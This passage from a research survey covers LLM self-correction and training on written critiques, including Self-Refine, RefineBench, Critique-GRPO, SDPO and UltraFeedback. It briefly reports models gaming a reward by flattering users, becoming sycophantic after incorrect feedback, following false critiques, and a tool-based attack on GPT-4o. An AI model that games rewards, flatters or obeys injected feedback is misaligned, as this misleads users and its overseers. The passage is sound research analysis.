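The other objection concerns Self-Refine's task of writing with given concepts. The original prompt did not clearly tell the model to use all of them, and this requirement became clear only in the feedback. When Huang and colleagues put it in the first prompt, the first answers covered 81.8 per cent of the concepts, compared with 67.0 per cent for Self-Refine's revised answers under the original prompt. Adding the Self-Refine loop to the new prompt lowered coverage to 75.1 per cent.

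This does not contradict Constitutional AI. Huang and colleagues accept that self-correction can improve the style and safety of answers, because a model can often identify inappropriate responses. A helpful model that explains how to steal groceries could have identified the advice as harmful if it had been prompted to check.

### Outside checks

Everyone in the dispute agrees that good outside information helps. Running a model's code can show which tests fail, and a search engine can supply a missing fact. Tayal and colleagues describe the weakness of unaided self-critique as circularity, because the critic has the same blind spots as the writer and rereading won't supply a fact the model lacks. Tests and tools add information from outside the model, but many tasks have no test to run, and a model can still misread an accurate error message and repair the wrong part of its program.

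Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, compared methods with and without tools on about 100 questions from each of seven datasets. The contrast was clearest for Reflexion, a method in which the model writes a reflection on its attempt and tries again. Averaged over several models, Reflexion lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by 11 points without tools and raised it by 7 with them. On algebra problems, it lowered accuracy by 13 points without tools and raised it by 7 with them. But CRITIC, another method that uses tools, lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 9 points.

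Some methods without tools also did well in this comparison, but this may be only weak evidence against Huang and colleagues. Self-Refine raised the average score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 18.6 to 40.7 per cent. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. The lower starting score suggests a problem with the first prompt or with how the answers were extracted, and a second attempt may have fixed that problem without correcting any reasoning.

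### Training a model to correct itself

A model that fails to correct an error may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these by placing the same error in two positions. In one condition the user states that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the model's own unfinished reply contains the statement, and the model continues from there. The "blind spot" compares the accuracy of the final answers:

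blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply) / (accuracy when it is in the user's message)

If a model recovers from 80 per cent of errors in the user's message but only 20 per cent of identical errors in its own reply, its blind spot is 75 per cent. The average was 64.5 per cent for 14 open non-reasoning models, which do not work through a problem at length before they answer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4 per cent. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89 per cent.

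Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. Words such as "wait" and "however" are almost absent from ordinary collections of example answers but common in text that reasoning models generate. Training on 5,306 examples of error correction reduced the blind spot by 76 per cent.

Planted errors may exaggerate what such training can do. When Tsui showed models their own naturally occurring errors as if a user had made them, the models caught only 4 to 11 per cent, so it is unclear whether they had the knowledge to avoid most of their real mistakes. Phan and colleagues similarly found that reasoning models silently recovered from planted errors far more often than from their own.

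The same difference hampers training. According to *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), Kumar and colleagues found in 2024 that training on example corrections failed in two ways. Some models learned to fix the mistakes in the examples but not their own, and others learned to give a strong first answer and then hardly change it. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) strengthens the first finding, because models still failed to correct themselves after training on artificial errors chosen to cover the plausible mistakes.

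Reinforcement learning avoids the mismatch because the model practises on its own answers. In *Multi-Layer GRPO* (2025), the model solves a problem, then checks its own solution and earns a reward for finding and fixing errors. Before this training, asking the model to reflect lowered its accuracy in every case, mostly because it changed right answers to wrong ones. After training, the model changed its answers more selectively. The model still needs some competence in the subject. In *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, models that reasoned poorly in Korean did not learn to correct their mistakes in Korean through reinforcement learning.

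*Double-Checker* (2025) trains reasoning models on written critiques, each with an analysis of the solution, suggestions for improvement and a judgement of whether the answer is right. The researchers prompted the critic differently for correct and incorrect answers, which gave it a hint about the verdict. Here too, training uses the outside information that Huang and colleagues found missing, but the finished model works without it.

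### Reasoning models and the same limit

Reasoning models often check their work before giving a first answer, so one might expect them to do better than GPT-4 did in 2023. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models, including many reasoning models, on 1,000 hard problems from 11 fields, among them law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem had a checklist of about ten requirements, and an answer passed only if GPT-4.1 judged that it met them all.

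| Model | First answer | After five turns, no feedback | After five turns, told which items it had missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |

No model gained more than 2.6 points on its own. DeepSeek-R1's behaviour may explain why an extra round adds so little. It repeatedly reconsidered its answers during its first attempts, but its later turns used about 70 per cent less reasoning and mostly confirmed what it had already written.

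Lee and colleagues conclude that the models can make corrections but cannot find what needs correcting. In a follow-up experiment, they showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the whole checklist without revealing which items it had missed, and its score after five turns rose from 31.3 to 75.8 per cent. This suggests that much of what the model lacked was also information about how GPT-4.1 would mark the answer. Huang and colleagues had criticised Self-Refine on the same grounds, because its first prompt left out a requirement that appeared in the feedback. A checklist in the first prompt might have made many of the revisions unnecessary.

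In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results from five newer models tested without outside feedback. Self-correction improved the models' pooled results on every test. The largest gains were on logical formulas, where a model can check a proposed solution line by line. Mistral Large's score rose from 35 to 65 per cent, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97 to 100. The models changed right answers to wrong ones in at most 2.1 per cent of these problems.

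On harder multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75 per cent of the answers and changed 13.25 per cent from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell slightly. In the word game Codenames, it replaced its clue in about 99 per cent of turns, and its score dropped.

These results qualify the 2023 claim by showing that newer models can improve some reasoning without help. The results are weaker evidence that critiques are useful. On the logical formulas, the models reviewed their first solution and wrote another, with no separate critique. Stav and colleagues did ask for a critique on the reasoning and expert-knowledge questions, where the gains were generally smaller, but they did not test both procedures on the same questions or compare self-correction with a majority vote over several answers. *Reward Engine* (2026), a paper on automatically built evaluators, notes earlier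 evidence that asking again can by itself account for gains credited to critique.

Better models may not remove the limit by themselves. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), weaker models fixed their errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one. The paper's proposed explanation is that a strong model already avoids shallow mistakes, so the ones it still makes are harder to fix. In the formula above, such a model has a high *a* and a low *q*, and both make self-correction less likely to help.

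### Self-critique as a reward

A model's judgement of its own answers can also become a training reward. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, describes such a method in its 2025 technical report on the language model Kimi K2, for tasks such as creative writing where no program can check the result. K2 writes several responses and then, in the role of critic, compares them in pairs against a set of rubrics. Some rubrics cover general qualities such as clarity and relevance. Others are meant to stop K2 from raising its reward through tricks, such as opening with a compliment to the user. Moonshot's staff wrote more rubrics for particular kinds of request. Moonshot calls the method self-critique, but the reward comes from the ranking of the responses, so a good explanation doesn't affect the reward unless it leads to a better ranking.

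The danger is the circularity that Tayal and colleagues describe, in which a critic that favours a certain fault leads training to produce more of it. Moonshot tries to address this by updating the critic throughout reinforcement learning with results from tasks that have checkable answers, in the hope that better judgement on those tasks will carry over to others. This transfer is plausible for habits such as reading an answer carefully, but less so for taste, since practice at checking sums does not obviously improve judgement of short stories. Moonshot also acknowledges that its rubrics may favour confident answers even when a question is ambiguous, because they discourage caveats.

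## Learning from written feedback, from human comments to reinforcement learning

Rewriting an answer in response to a critique improves only that answer. Since 2022, researchers have tried to improve a model's first answers by training it on the answers it writes after reading critiques.

### Imitation learning from language feedback

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) described an early version in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, using summaries of posts on the discussion site Reddit. They later named the method imitation learning from language feedback (ILF). It has five steps:

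1. A model summarises a post.
2. A person writes a comment on the summary.
3. The model receives the post, the summary and the comment, and writes several refinements.
4. An automatic score picks the refinement that best takes up the comment.
5. The researchers fine-tune a model to produce that refinement from the post alone.

The last step does not include the comment, so the finished model can work without comments. The model also learns nothing from a comment that did not affect the refinement. Anthropic's Constitutional AI later followed much the same steps, but a model wrote the critiques.

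In 2022, the researchers wrote 100 comments themselves and generated 20 refinements for each. They then used a text-similarity model to choose the refinement closest in meaning to each comment. People preferred summaries from a model trained on the chosen refinements to those written by Reddit users 51 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained on the unrefined summaries. The result was promising but uncertain, because the test covered only 100 posts and each figure had a standard error of 5 points.

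*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) reported a larger experiment. For about 5,000 summaries, paid annotators commented on the most important shortcoming. They also wrote their own summary of every post and chose between two others. The data and human evaluations cost $40,000. With comments from many different people, selecting refinements by similarity in meaning no longer worked better than chance. The researchers instead asked a model whether each refinement incorporated the comment and used the probability of "Yes" as the score, much as OpenAI had done for critiqueability.

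| Method | Preferred to the annotator's summary |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 trained to follow instructions | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on unrefined summaries | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on annotators' summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on refinements (ILF) | 31.3% |
| The ILF model, with a reward model choosing the best of 64 summaries | 50.8% |

The fall from 51 to 31 per cent is partly due to a harder comparison, since people preferred the annotators' summaries to those written by Reddit users 72 per cent of the time. ILF beat training on human summaries by 2.4 points, with a standard error of 1.7 on each score. This lead is weak evidence on its own, but ILF was also ahead with 100 and with 1,000 examples. The best result also required a reward model trained on preference labels and 64 attempts at each summary.

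The comments themselves had a fairly modest effect on how often people preferred the refinements. When the model rewrote a summary without a comment, people preferred the new version to the original 59.4 per cent of the time. With a comment, the figure was 63.9 per cent, and choosing the best of five refinements raised it to 69.1 per cent. The model also addressed the annotator's main point more often with the comment (49.6 per cent of refinements) than without it (30.8 per cent).

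Small models could hardly use comments. The largest GPT-3 model produced exactly the right text 38.5 per cent of the time when asked to delete particular offensive words from a sentence, and the next largest did so 8.2 per cent of the time.

### Human and model comments on code

Programs, unlike summaries, can be tested objectively for success. In *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) applied ILF to short Python exercises and kept a refinement only if it passed the exercise's unit tests. One exercise asked for the sum of the three lowest positive numbers in a list. The model's program sorted the list and added the first three numbers, so for −5, 0, 2, 3 and 4 it would return −3 instead of 9. The annotator pointed out that the program had to ignore zero and negative numbers, and the refinement added a line to filter them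 out.

The model, CodeGen, had 6.1 billion parameters. Annotators commented on and corrected its programs for exercises it had failed in all 30 attempts. Each example took 27 minutes and cost $23 on average. Chen and colleagues used 44 examples to train a copy of CodeGen to write refinements from comments. With the help of human comments, the copy then solved 78 of 128 further exercises, and those 78 programs became the training data for the final model. For comparison, InstructGPT wrote both the comments and the refinements.

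| Training data | Programs that passed on the first attempt |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| Refinements based on human comments | 36% |
| Programs corrected by the annotators | 33% |
| Reference solutions supplied with the exercises | 22% |
| InstructGPT's refinements, one example in its prompt | 19% |
| InstructGPT's refinements, two examples in its prompt | 25% |

Human comments raised the pass rate by 10 points, while InstructGPT's comments and refinements lowered it, sometimes slightly and sometimes substantially. More comments from InstructGPT helped a little, but human comments still worked better. Chen and colleagues read and compared 50 comments from each source.

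| Measure | Human comments | InstructGPT's comments |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 69 | 24 |
| Bugs addressed per comment | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Found nothing to correct | 0% | 14% |
| Unrelated to the program | 0% | 8% |

Every program in the sample was wrong, so a comment such as "Great job!" had missed the bug. But the comparison overstates the difference between a typical person and InstructGPT, because Chen and colleagues had checked the human comments by hand and removed incorrect ones. It is therefore unsurprising that none of the remaining ones was irrelevant.

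The final pass rates are also hard to attribute to the comments alone, because the two conditions used different models to write the refinements. InstructGPT often repaired a program correctly after writing a useless comment about it, so the training data included good programs that the critiques had not helped produce. A cleaner experiment would have given both sets of comments to the same refining model.

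A separate test showed that the content of human comments mattered. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the comments so that each program was paired with a comment about a different one, the share of exercises that CodeGen repaired within ten attempts fell from 13.8 to 4.0 per cent. Refinements passed less often when the comment addressed more bugs.

### Critique-GRPO

ILF collects comments on the mistakes a model makes before training. Once the model improves, it makes different mistakes and needs new comments, which are expensive if people write them. A language model can supply critiques continuously, which makes it practical to use them in reinforcement learning.

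Critique-GRPO, from *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), adds critiques to an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, the model answers the same question several times, and each answer earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the simplest version, the training signal, called the advantage, is

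advantage = reward − average reward of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If every answer is wrong, every reward equals the average of 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. Zhang and colleagues found that one model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, still failed all four attempts at about 29 per cent of its training questions after GRPO training.

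Critique-GRPO tries to rescue those questions:

1. The model writes seven answers. A program checks them against the answer key, and OpenAI's GPT-4o writes a critique of each.
2. If all seven are wrong, the model refines them using the critiques. One refinement joins the group, with preference for a correct one.
3. The algorithm computes the advantages for all eight answers and updates the model on the first attempts and the refinement together.

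Suppose the seven first attempts fail and the refinement is correct. The average reward is 1/8, so the refinement has an advantage of 0.875 and each failed attempt has −0.125. The model now has a correct answer to learn from on a question that taught it nothing under GRPO. As in ILF, the update makes the refinement more likely given only the question.

The refinement may contain steps that the model would almost never write without the critique. Critique-GRPO therefore changes the weight of each token (a word or part of a word) in the update. If the model currently gives a token of the refinement probability p, the algorithm uses p / (p + 0.1) instead of the usual ratio between new and old probabilities. Tokens with a probability of about 0.1 then affect learning the most, and those with a probability near 1 affect it less.

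### Three kinds of critique

Zhang and colleagues compared three kinds of critique. The first, a right/wrong critique, contains only the sentence "The generated solution is incorrect." The second adds the correct final answer. The third is a step-by-step explanation by GPT-4o that ends with a verdict.

To compare the kinds of critique, the researchers first trained models with ordinary GRPO and collected the questions a model still got wrong in all four attempts. The model then refined its failed answers using each kind of critique. In separate runs, they trained models with Critique-GRPO from the start and averaged the results on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

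| Critique | Correct refinements, Qwen2.5-7B | Correct refinements, Qwen3-8B | Test average after training, Qwen2.5-7B | Test average after training, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (improved GRPO) | – | – | 42.7% | 64.5% |
| Right/wrong | 2.1% | 3.3% | 44.6% | 66.0% |
| Right/wrong with the answer | 2.0% | 3.7% | 45.3% | 66.3% |
| Step-by-step | 36.5% | 10.6% | 47.1% | 68.3% |

The table overstates the success of the step-by-step critiques a little, because it counts only the wrong answers for which GPT-4o produced a usable critique. Those made up only 60 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers and 50 per cent of Qwen3-8B's. If the rest count as failures, the success rates fall to about 22 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and 5 per cent for Qwen3-8B. That is still well above the rate for right/wrong critiques with Qwen2.5-7B, but only slightly above it with Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model that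 had few failures left and presumably only hard ones.

Zhang and colleagues give a theoretical reason why explanations should help. Suppose a solution has L steps with S options at each. A learner told only whether the whole solution is right may have to search up to S^L combinations. If a critique identifies the first wrong step, the learner can settle one step at a time and needs about L × S attempts. If it also supplies the correction, about L attempts are enough. For five steps with ten options each, the three figures are 100,000, 50 and 5. The argument assumes that the critic is always right and that the learner always follows it. Real critiques also become less useful when they are too long. Tripling their length to about 2,080 tokens lowered Qwen2.5-7B's test average from 47.1 to 46.0.

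Reinforcement learning did better than ILF's method in this comparison. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on a fixed set of correct refinements, as ILF does, averaged 35.2 per cent. Even ordinary GRPO, which used no critiques, averaged 41.2 per cent.

### Self-distillation from feedback

Two methods from early 2026 use text feedback to turn the model into its own teacher. Song and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning over a two-turn exchange improved the second answer but barely changed the first. The model learned to use feedback, which its users would not normally supply. They therefore train the model to produce the second answer on its first attempt.

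The choice of which average the algorithm subtracts matters here. Suppose two of eight first attempts are right and, after feedback, all eight second attempts are. Subtracting the average score of the second attempts gives each of them an advantage of 1 − 1 = 0, so the model would learn nothing from perfect feedback. Song and colleagues instead subtract the average of the first attempts, which gives 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. They show that fine-tuning on only the correct refinements, roughly as ILF does, is a special case of their method that subtracts no average. This special case performed worse in their tests because it learned nothing from failed refinements. Their full method beat GRPO on reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing.

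Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) do without the second answer in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. Their method, SDPO, runs the first answer through the model again with the feedback added to the prompt, and measures how the feedback changes the probability of each token:

advantage of a token = log [ P(token, given the feedback) / P(token, without it) ]

If the feedback lowers a token's probability from 0.8 to 0.1, the advantage is log(0.125), or about −2.1, and training makes that token less likely. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, whereas SDPO can leave most of a program alone and change the line that caused the error. SDPO adds little computation because scoring existing text is much faster than generating new text.

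On competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy to 48.8 per cent, compared with 41.2 for GRPO, and it reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. The feedback consisted of error messages and failed tests, which are more reliable than most critiques, so the result may not carry over to feedback written by a person or a model. *MulFeRL* (2026) adapts SDPO to comments written by GPT-4o and compares it with reinforcement learning methods given the same number of answers and comments.

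### Critiques, leaked answers and extra computation

A model can improve in these experiments without learning from criticism, because the critic may reveal the correct answer or the method may give the model more attempts.

In Critique-GRPO, GPT-4o had the answer key when it wrote its critiques. One published critique of a geometry solution lists the errors, sets out the correct approach and ends with the correct result, 7/25. A model that follows such a critique is partly copying a solution. The correct approach is probably more valuable than the final answer, since adding the bare answer to a right/wrong critique made almost no difference to the refinements. That result is puzzling, because the model could have passed the check by repeating the answer it had been given.

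Zhang and colleagues also had Qwen3-8B critique its own answers. With the answer key, this worked about as well as using GPT-4o, averaging 68.1 per cent against 68.3. Without the key, the average was 66.1, but the model also had to judge which answers deserved a reward, so the 2-point loss cannot be attributed to the critiques alone. This version still did better than GRPO with the key. These results suggest that a stronger critic was not essential and that leaked answers explain only part of the gain.

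For both models, right/wrong critiques, which give no explanation, produced a little over two-fifths of the gain that step-by-step critiques did. They contain no more information than the reward, so their benefit must come from the second attempt and from how the algorithm learns from it.

The breakdown for Qwen2.5-7B supports the same conclusion. Starting from the improved version of GRPO, adding a randomly chosen refinement based on a step-by-step critique raised the average by 0.6 points, and choosing better refinements added 0.7. Giving more weight to unlikely tokens added 3.1. This change applies only to refinements, so it could not have been made without them. But about 70 per cent of the 3.1 points came from one mathematics competition, where the score rose from 45 to 62.5 per cent. The competition has only 40 questions, so the size of the 3.1-point gain is uncertain.

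Extra computation on the model being trained is a less likely explanation. Both methods updated the model on eight answers per question, and Critique-GRPO increased training time by 2 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and 6.5 per cent for Qwen3-8B. Those figures cover the researchers' own processors and exclude GPT-4o's work on OpenAI's.

SDPO has a different kind of leak. If any attempt in the group is correct, the model scores the failed attempts with that solution in the prompt and without the error message. The model wrote the solution itself, but on such questions it is not learning from text feedback about its mistake. Hübotter and colleagues also tested SDPO on science questions and tool use without text feedback, and it still averaged 70.2 per cent to GRPO's 66.6. Most of that gain came from one model's results in chemistry, and SDPO did worse than GRPO in three of the ten combinations of model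 and subject.

The most convincing evidence that the text itself helps comes from very hard programming problems, for which fewer than 3 per cent of Qwen3-8B's sets of 64 attempts contained a correct solution. Until the first success, there is no correct solution to show the model and every reward is zero. SDPO still learned from the error messages and found a solution in about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling.

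### Learning to obey wrong critiques

Tayal and colleagues argue that the risk of models obeying wrong critiques comes mainly from methods that keep the critique in the training input, because the model then practises making changes in response to criticism. They cite earlier evidence that incorrect feedback, even when well-meant, makes models sycophantic, so that they agree with users who are wrong.

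The methods in this section differ in how well they protect against wrong critiques. In the code version of ILF, a refinement that follows a bad comment will usually fail the unit tests, and the researchers discard it. Critique-GRPO and Song and colleagues' method score refinements against the original task, so one that follows a false critique to a wrong answer earns no reward. The summary version of ILF lacks this safeguard because its scoring model rates refinements on whether they incorporate the comment. If an annotator has misread the post, the refinement that repeats the misreading most faithfully may score highest.

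SDPO is also vulnerable to misleading feedback, because the feedback directly determines which tokens become less likely. In an example from Hübotter and colleagues, a user asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes one that includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Most people would take "from 1 to n" to include n, so the first answer was arguably right, although Hübotter and colleagues present the example as a case of the model finding its error. The feedback may express what this user wanted, but training on it would also push the model towards leaving out n for other users who make the same request.

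Checks on the final answer do not fully solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite any critique whose verdict disagreed with the answer key. This removes wrong verdicts from the training data, but it also means that the model rarely sees a critique it should reject. When they swapped "correct" and "incorrect" in the verdicts, the model's outputs became increasingly random and its performance fell. This shows that the model was using the critiques and did not learn to ignore them when they became unreliable.

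To test directly whether a model follows critiques even when they are wrong, researchers could give it a correct answer with a false critique and count how often it changes the answer, before and after training. They would also need to measure how often it ignores sound critiques, since a model that rejected all criticism would pass the first test. Zhang and colleagues found that their models sometimes failed to act on sound critiques, and attribute this to a lack of training in refinement. More training in refinement could make models more likely to follow both useful and harmful critiques.

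Tayal and colleagues also consider people who deliberately give false feedback. They cite an attack through a model's tools that succeeded 96.7 per cent of the time against GPT-4o, and they recommend recording where feedback comes from so that a model can trust some sources more than others. This would help against an attacker, but much less against a trusted critic who makes an honest mistake.

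## UltraFeedback: GPT-4 critiques and scores as training data

The critiques in Critique-GRPO concern answers that one model has just written, so they are of little use for training another. UltraFeedback is a fixed dataset of answers, scores and critiques that any developer can download. OpenBMB (2023) released it in September 2023, and *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) explains how the dataset was built. Large companies already trained their models on preferences, but open-source developers had only small or specialised preference datasets because human annotation was so expensive. Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 for all the annotation.

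GPT-4 gave two separate sets of feedback on the same answers, one mainly scores and the other mainly critiques. Most developers have used only the numbers, but the critiques later helped expose errors in them.

### Instructions and answers

Cui and colleagues took 63,967 instructions from six public datasets. Twenty thousand came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT. Other datasets test for particular faults. FalseQA, for example, contains questions with false premises.

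The researchers had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each instruction, for a total of 255,864 answers. The pool ranged from GPT-4 and Google's Bard to much weaker open models such as Alpaca-7B. It included several sizes of the same model, such as WizardLM with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, so that answers in much the same style could differ in quality. If every good answer came from one family of models, a reward model could learn to recognise that family's style and ignore quality.

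Each model also received a randomly chosen principle before it answered. One principle was to use words such as "probably" when unsure, and another was to end the answer with its confidence as a percentage.

### Two kinds of feedback

| | Aspect scores | Critiques |
|---|---|---|
| What GPT-4 read | The instruction and all four answers | The instruction and one answer |
| Its role | An assessor with a written scoring standard | A teacher who helps the writer improve |
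| What it wrote | A short rationale for each score | Weaknesses and specific suggestions |
| Its number | 1 to 5 on each of four aspects | One overall score from 1 to 10 |
| Model trained on the result | UltraRM, a reward model | UltraCM, a critic model |

The four aspects were instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Honesty meant expressing uncertainty where the model did not know. GPT-4 assessed one aspect at a time and saw all four answers together, so that it would hold them to the same standard.

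In one published example, a user asks when to take vitamin D supplements. GPT-4 gave a two-sentence answer from Falcon-40B a 3 for instruction-following and gave its own answer a 4. Two longer answers, from LLaMA2-70B and UltraLM-13B, each got a 5. The rationale for the 3 was that the answer "lacks detail" and does not cover the factors that might affect the timing. This justifies the score but gives little guidance for improving the answer.

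The second prompt was meant to provide that help by asking GPT-4 to describe an answer's weaknesses and suggest improvements, without giving away the correct answer or adding requirements beyond the instruction. The critiques averaged 143 tokens, nearly half the length of the answers. GPT-4 gave the overall score only after writing the critique, as many LLM judges do.

GPT-4 therefore scored its own answers as well as those of other models. OpenAI's models received the highest average scores on every aspect, which Cui and colleagues take as a sign that the scores reflect ability. The same result would be expected if GPT-4 favoured its own answers, a bias that Lambert warns about.

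### UltraRM and the scores

To train UltraRM, Cui and colleagues averaged each answer's four aspect scores and compared answers to the same instruction. This gave 340,025 pairs. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA2-13B with a variation on the usual loss for reward models:

loss = −log σ(r(A) − r(B) − m)

Here A is the answer that GPT-4 scored higher, and m is a margin between 0 and 1 that grows with the gap between GPT-4's two scores. If the reward model scores A higher than B by 1, the loss is about 0.31 with a margin near 0 and 0.69 with a margin of 1. Training therefore pushes the reward model's scores for two answers further apart when GPT-4's scores differ by more, information that a plain preference label doesn't include.

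The researchers trained three versions and measured how often each predicted which of two answers people preferred, averaged across four datasets that include OpenAI's WebGPT.

| Training data | Average | WebGPT |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback's aspect scores only | 66.8% | 65.1% |
| Aspect scores and human preference datasets | 71.0% | 65.2% |
| Overall scores and human preference datasets | 69.9% | 62.0% |

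A reward model trained only on GPT-4's scores outperformed the open reward models available at the time, the best of which, among those with a complete set of results, averaged 60.1 per cent. Adding human preferences raised the average by about 4 points, but the added data came from the same sources as three of the four tests. On the fourth, WebGPT, which none of these versions had been trained on, the human data made almost no difference.

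The overall scores did 3.2 points worse than the aspect scores on WebGPT, even though GPT-4 had written a full critique before each one. Cui and colleagues suggest that scoring separate aspects may be more precise, and that showing GPT-4 four answers at once may keep its scoring consistent. The experiment changed both, so it cannot separate their effects. It also cannot show whether the critiques improved the overall scores, because GPT-4 did not also give overall scores without them.

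UltraRM improved the answers of a chat model, UltraLM-13B. When UltraRM chose the best of 16 answers, the share that beat an older OpenAI model rose from 76.5 to 91.5 per cent. Reinforcement learning against UltraRM raised UltraLM-13B's average win rate on three benchmarks by 16.8 points. GPT-4 also judged these comparisons, so the gains partly reflect how well UltraRM had learned to predict GPT-4's preferences.

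A smaller human evaluation suggests that people shared many of GPT-4's preferences. On 266 pairs, people preferred the reinforcement-learning model's answers 64.3 per cent of the time on average, and GPT-4 did so 67.3 per cent of the time. But their judgments differed widely on some instruction sets. On UltraChat instructions, GPT-4 preferred the model's answers in 61.0 per cent of comparisons, while people did so in only 46.3 per cent. On the harder Evol-Instruct instructions, people preferred them in 68.1 per cent of comparisons and GPT-4 in 57.1 per cent.

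### UltraCM and the critiques

UltraCM also started from LLaMA2-13B, but Cui and colleagues trained it only on the 255,864 critiques. They trained it to generate GPT-4's critique when given an instruction and an answer. These critiques follow one general idea of quality, whereas the open evaluator Prometheus was trained on GPT-4 critiques tied to custom rubrics.

The researchers tested UltraCM on 50 instructions from each of nine datasets covering everyday reasoning, open-ended requests, code and mathematics. Seven critics reviewed models' answers, and GPT-4 rated each critique from 1 to 7.

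| Critic | All nine datasets | Competition mathematics (MATH) | Short programs (MBPP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.17 | 5.98 | 6.48 |
| UltraCM | 5.92 | 5.84 | 5.56 |
| SelFee | 5.41 | 4.46 | 5.12 |
| WizardLM-13B | 5.40 | 4.30 | 5.34 |
| Vicuna-13B | 5.28 | 4.56 | 5.20 |
| LLaMA2-13B-Chat | 5.03 | 3.88 | 4.82 |
| Shepherd | 3.23 | 3.10 | 3.20 |

Cui and colleagues conclude that a model can learn to criticize, and that a trained critic gives better feedback than a model trained to do the task itself. They compared UltraCM with WizardLM, Vicuna and LLaMA2-Chat, which are general-purpose models of the same size and built on the same base. The results support their conclusion, at least when GPT-4 is the judge.

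Those standards are the main weakness of the test. GPT-4 had written every critique in UltraCM's training data, so a critic that copied GPT-4's tone and habits could have scored well without being more accurate. The test also included no human critiques. Shepherd's training data contained 1,317 human-written critiques, but its poor result is weak evidence about human critics. Shepherd's developers had not released the model, so Cui and colleagues used a version that other people had trained on the same small dataset.

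Sun and colleagues checked critiques claim by claim and found that UltraCM's precision was below 80 per cent, lower than that of human critiques. GPT-4 was again the judge, but any preference for style can influence a judgement about whether a particular claim is true less than it can influence an overall rating.

One published critique shows both UltraCM's value and its faults. It evaluates Vicuna-33B's answer to a word problem about a hotel that charges 1,000 pesos for 12 hours and 70 for each additional hour, or 1,600 for 24 hours. A guest stays from 5 p.m. to 10 a.m., and the task is to find how much he saves by paying the hourly rate instead of the 24-hour rate. The stay lasts 17 hours and costs 1,350 pesos, so he saves 250. Vicuna-33B counted 13 hours and answered 530.

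UltraCM's critique identified the mistake and gave the right length of stay, which is enough for a model to repair the answer. It then added a paragraph of general advice about double-checking calculations and avoiding rushed decisions. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that UltraCM's suggestions can be too long. UltraCM also scored the wrong answer 6 out of 10, so the answer could pass as acceptable if nobody read the critique.

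### Agreement with human annotators

Cui and colleagues tested how well GPT-4's judgements matched people's on 400 pairs of answers, 100 from UltraFeedback and the rest from three other sets of instructions. Three students independently marked each pair as a win, a loss or a tie. With three options, random marking would produce agreement about 33 per cent of the time.

GPT-4 agreed with an individual annotator 59.7 per cent of the time on average, while pairs of annotators agreed 54.7 to 58.1 per cent of the time. If chance agreement is one third, Cohen's kappa is about 0.40 between GPT-4 and an annotator and 0.34 between two annotators. GPT-4 thus agreed with annotators about as often as they agreed with one another, though neither level of agreement was high.

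GPT-4 also agreed with the majority of the three annotators 68.6 per cent of the time. The annotators' own rates were 60.3 to 63.3 per cent, but each annotator was compared with the majority view of GPT-4 and two other annotators. Because the comparison groups differed, GPT-4's higher agreement rate does not show that it represents the average person better than a person would.

These figures concern only verdicts, because the annotators did not assess GPT-4's critiques. The comparison also covers the dataset only partly, because on the three other sets of instructions GPT-4 compared two answers directly, which neither of the UltraFeedback prompts required.

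The average also hides a problem with reasoning tasks. GPT-4 and the annotators broadly agreed on writing and factual questions, but in code, mathematics and logic GPT-4 declared fewer ties and more losses for UltraLM than the annotators did. Cui and colleagues asked another expert to establish the correct answers. The expert counted a tie when both models were right or both were wrong, and otherwise a win for the model that was right. UltraLM won 42.1 per cent of these comparisons, tied 26.3 per cent and lost 31.6 per cent, close to what the annotators had found.

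GPT-4 had therefore probably underrated UltraLM's reasoning. One possible cause is that when two answers reached the same result, it preferred the one that was better presented. This preference may be reasonable when both answers are correct, but when both are wrong, it trains a reward model to score one wrong answer above another.

### How the critiques dropped out of use

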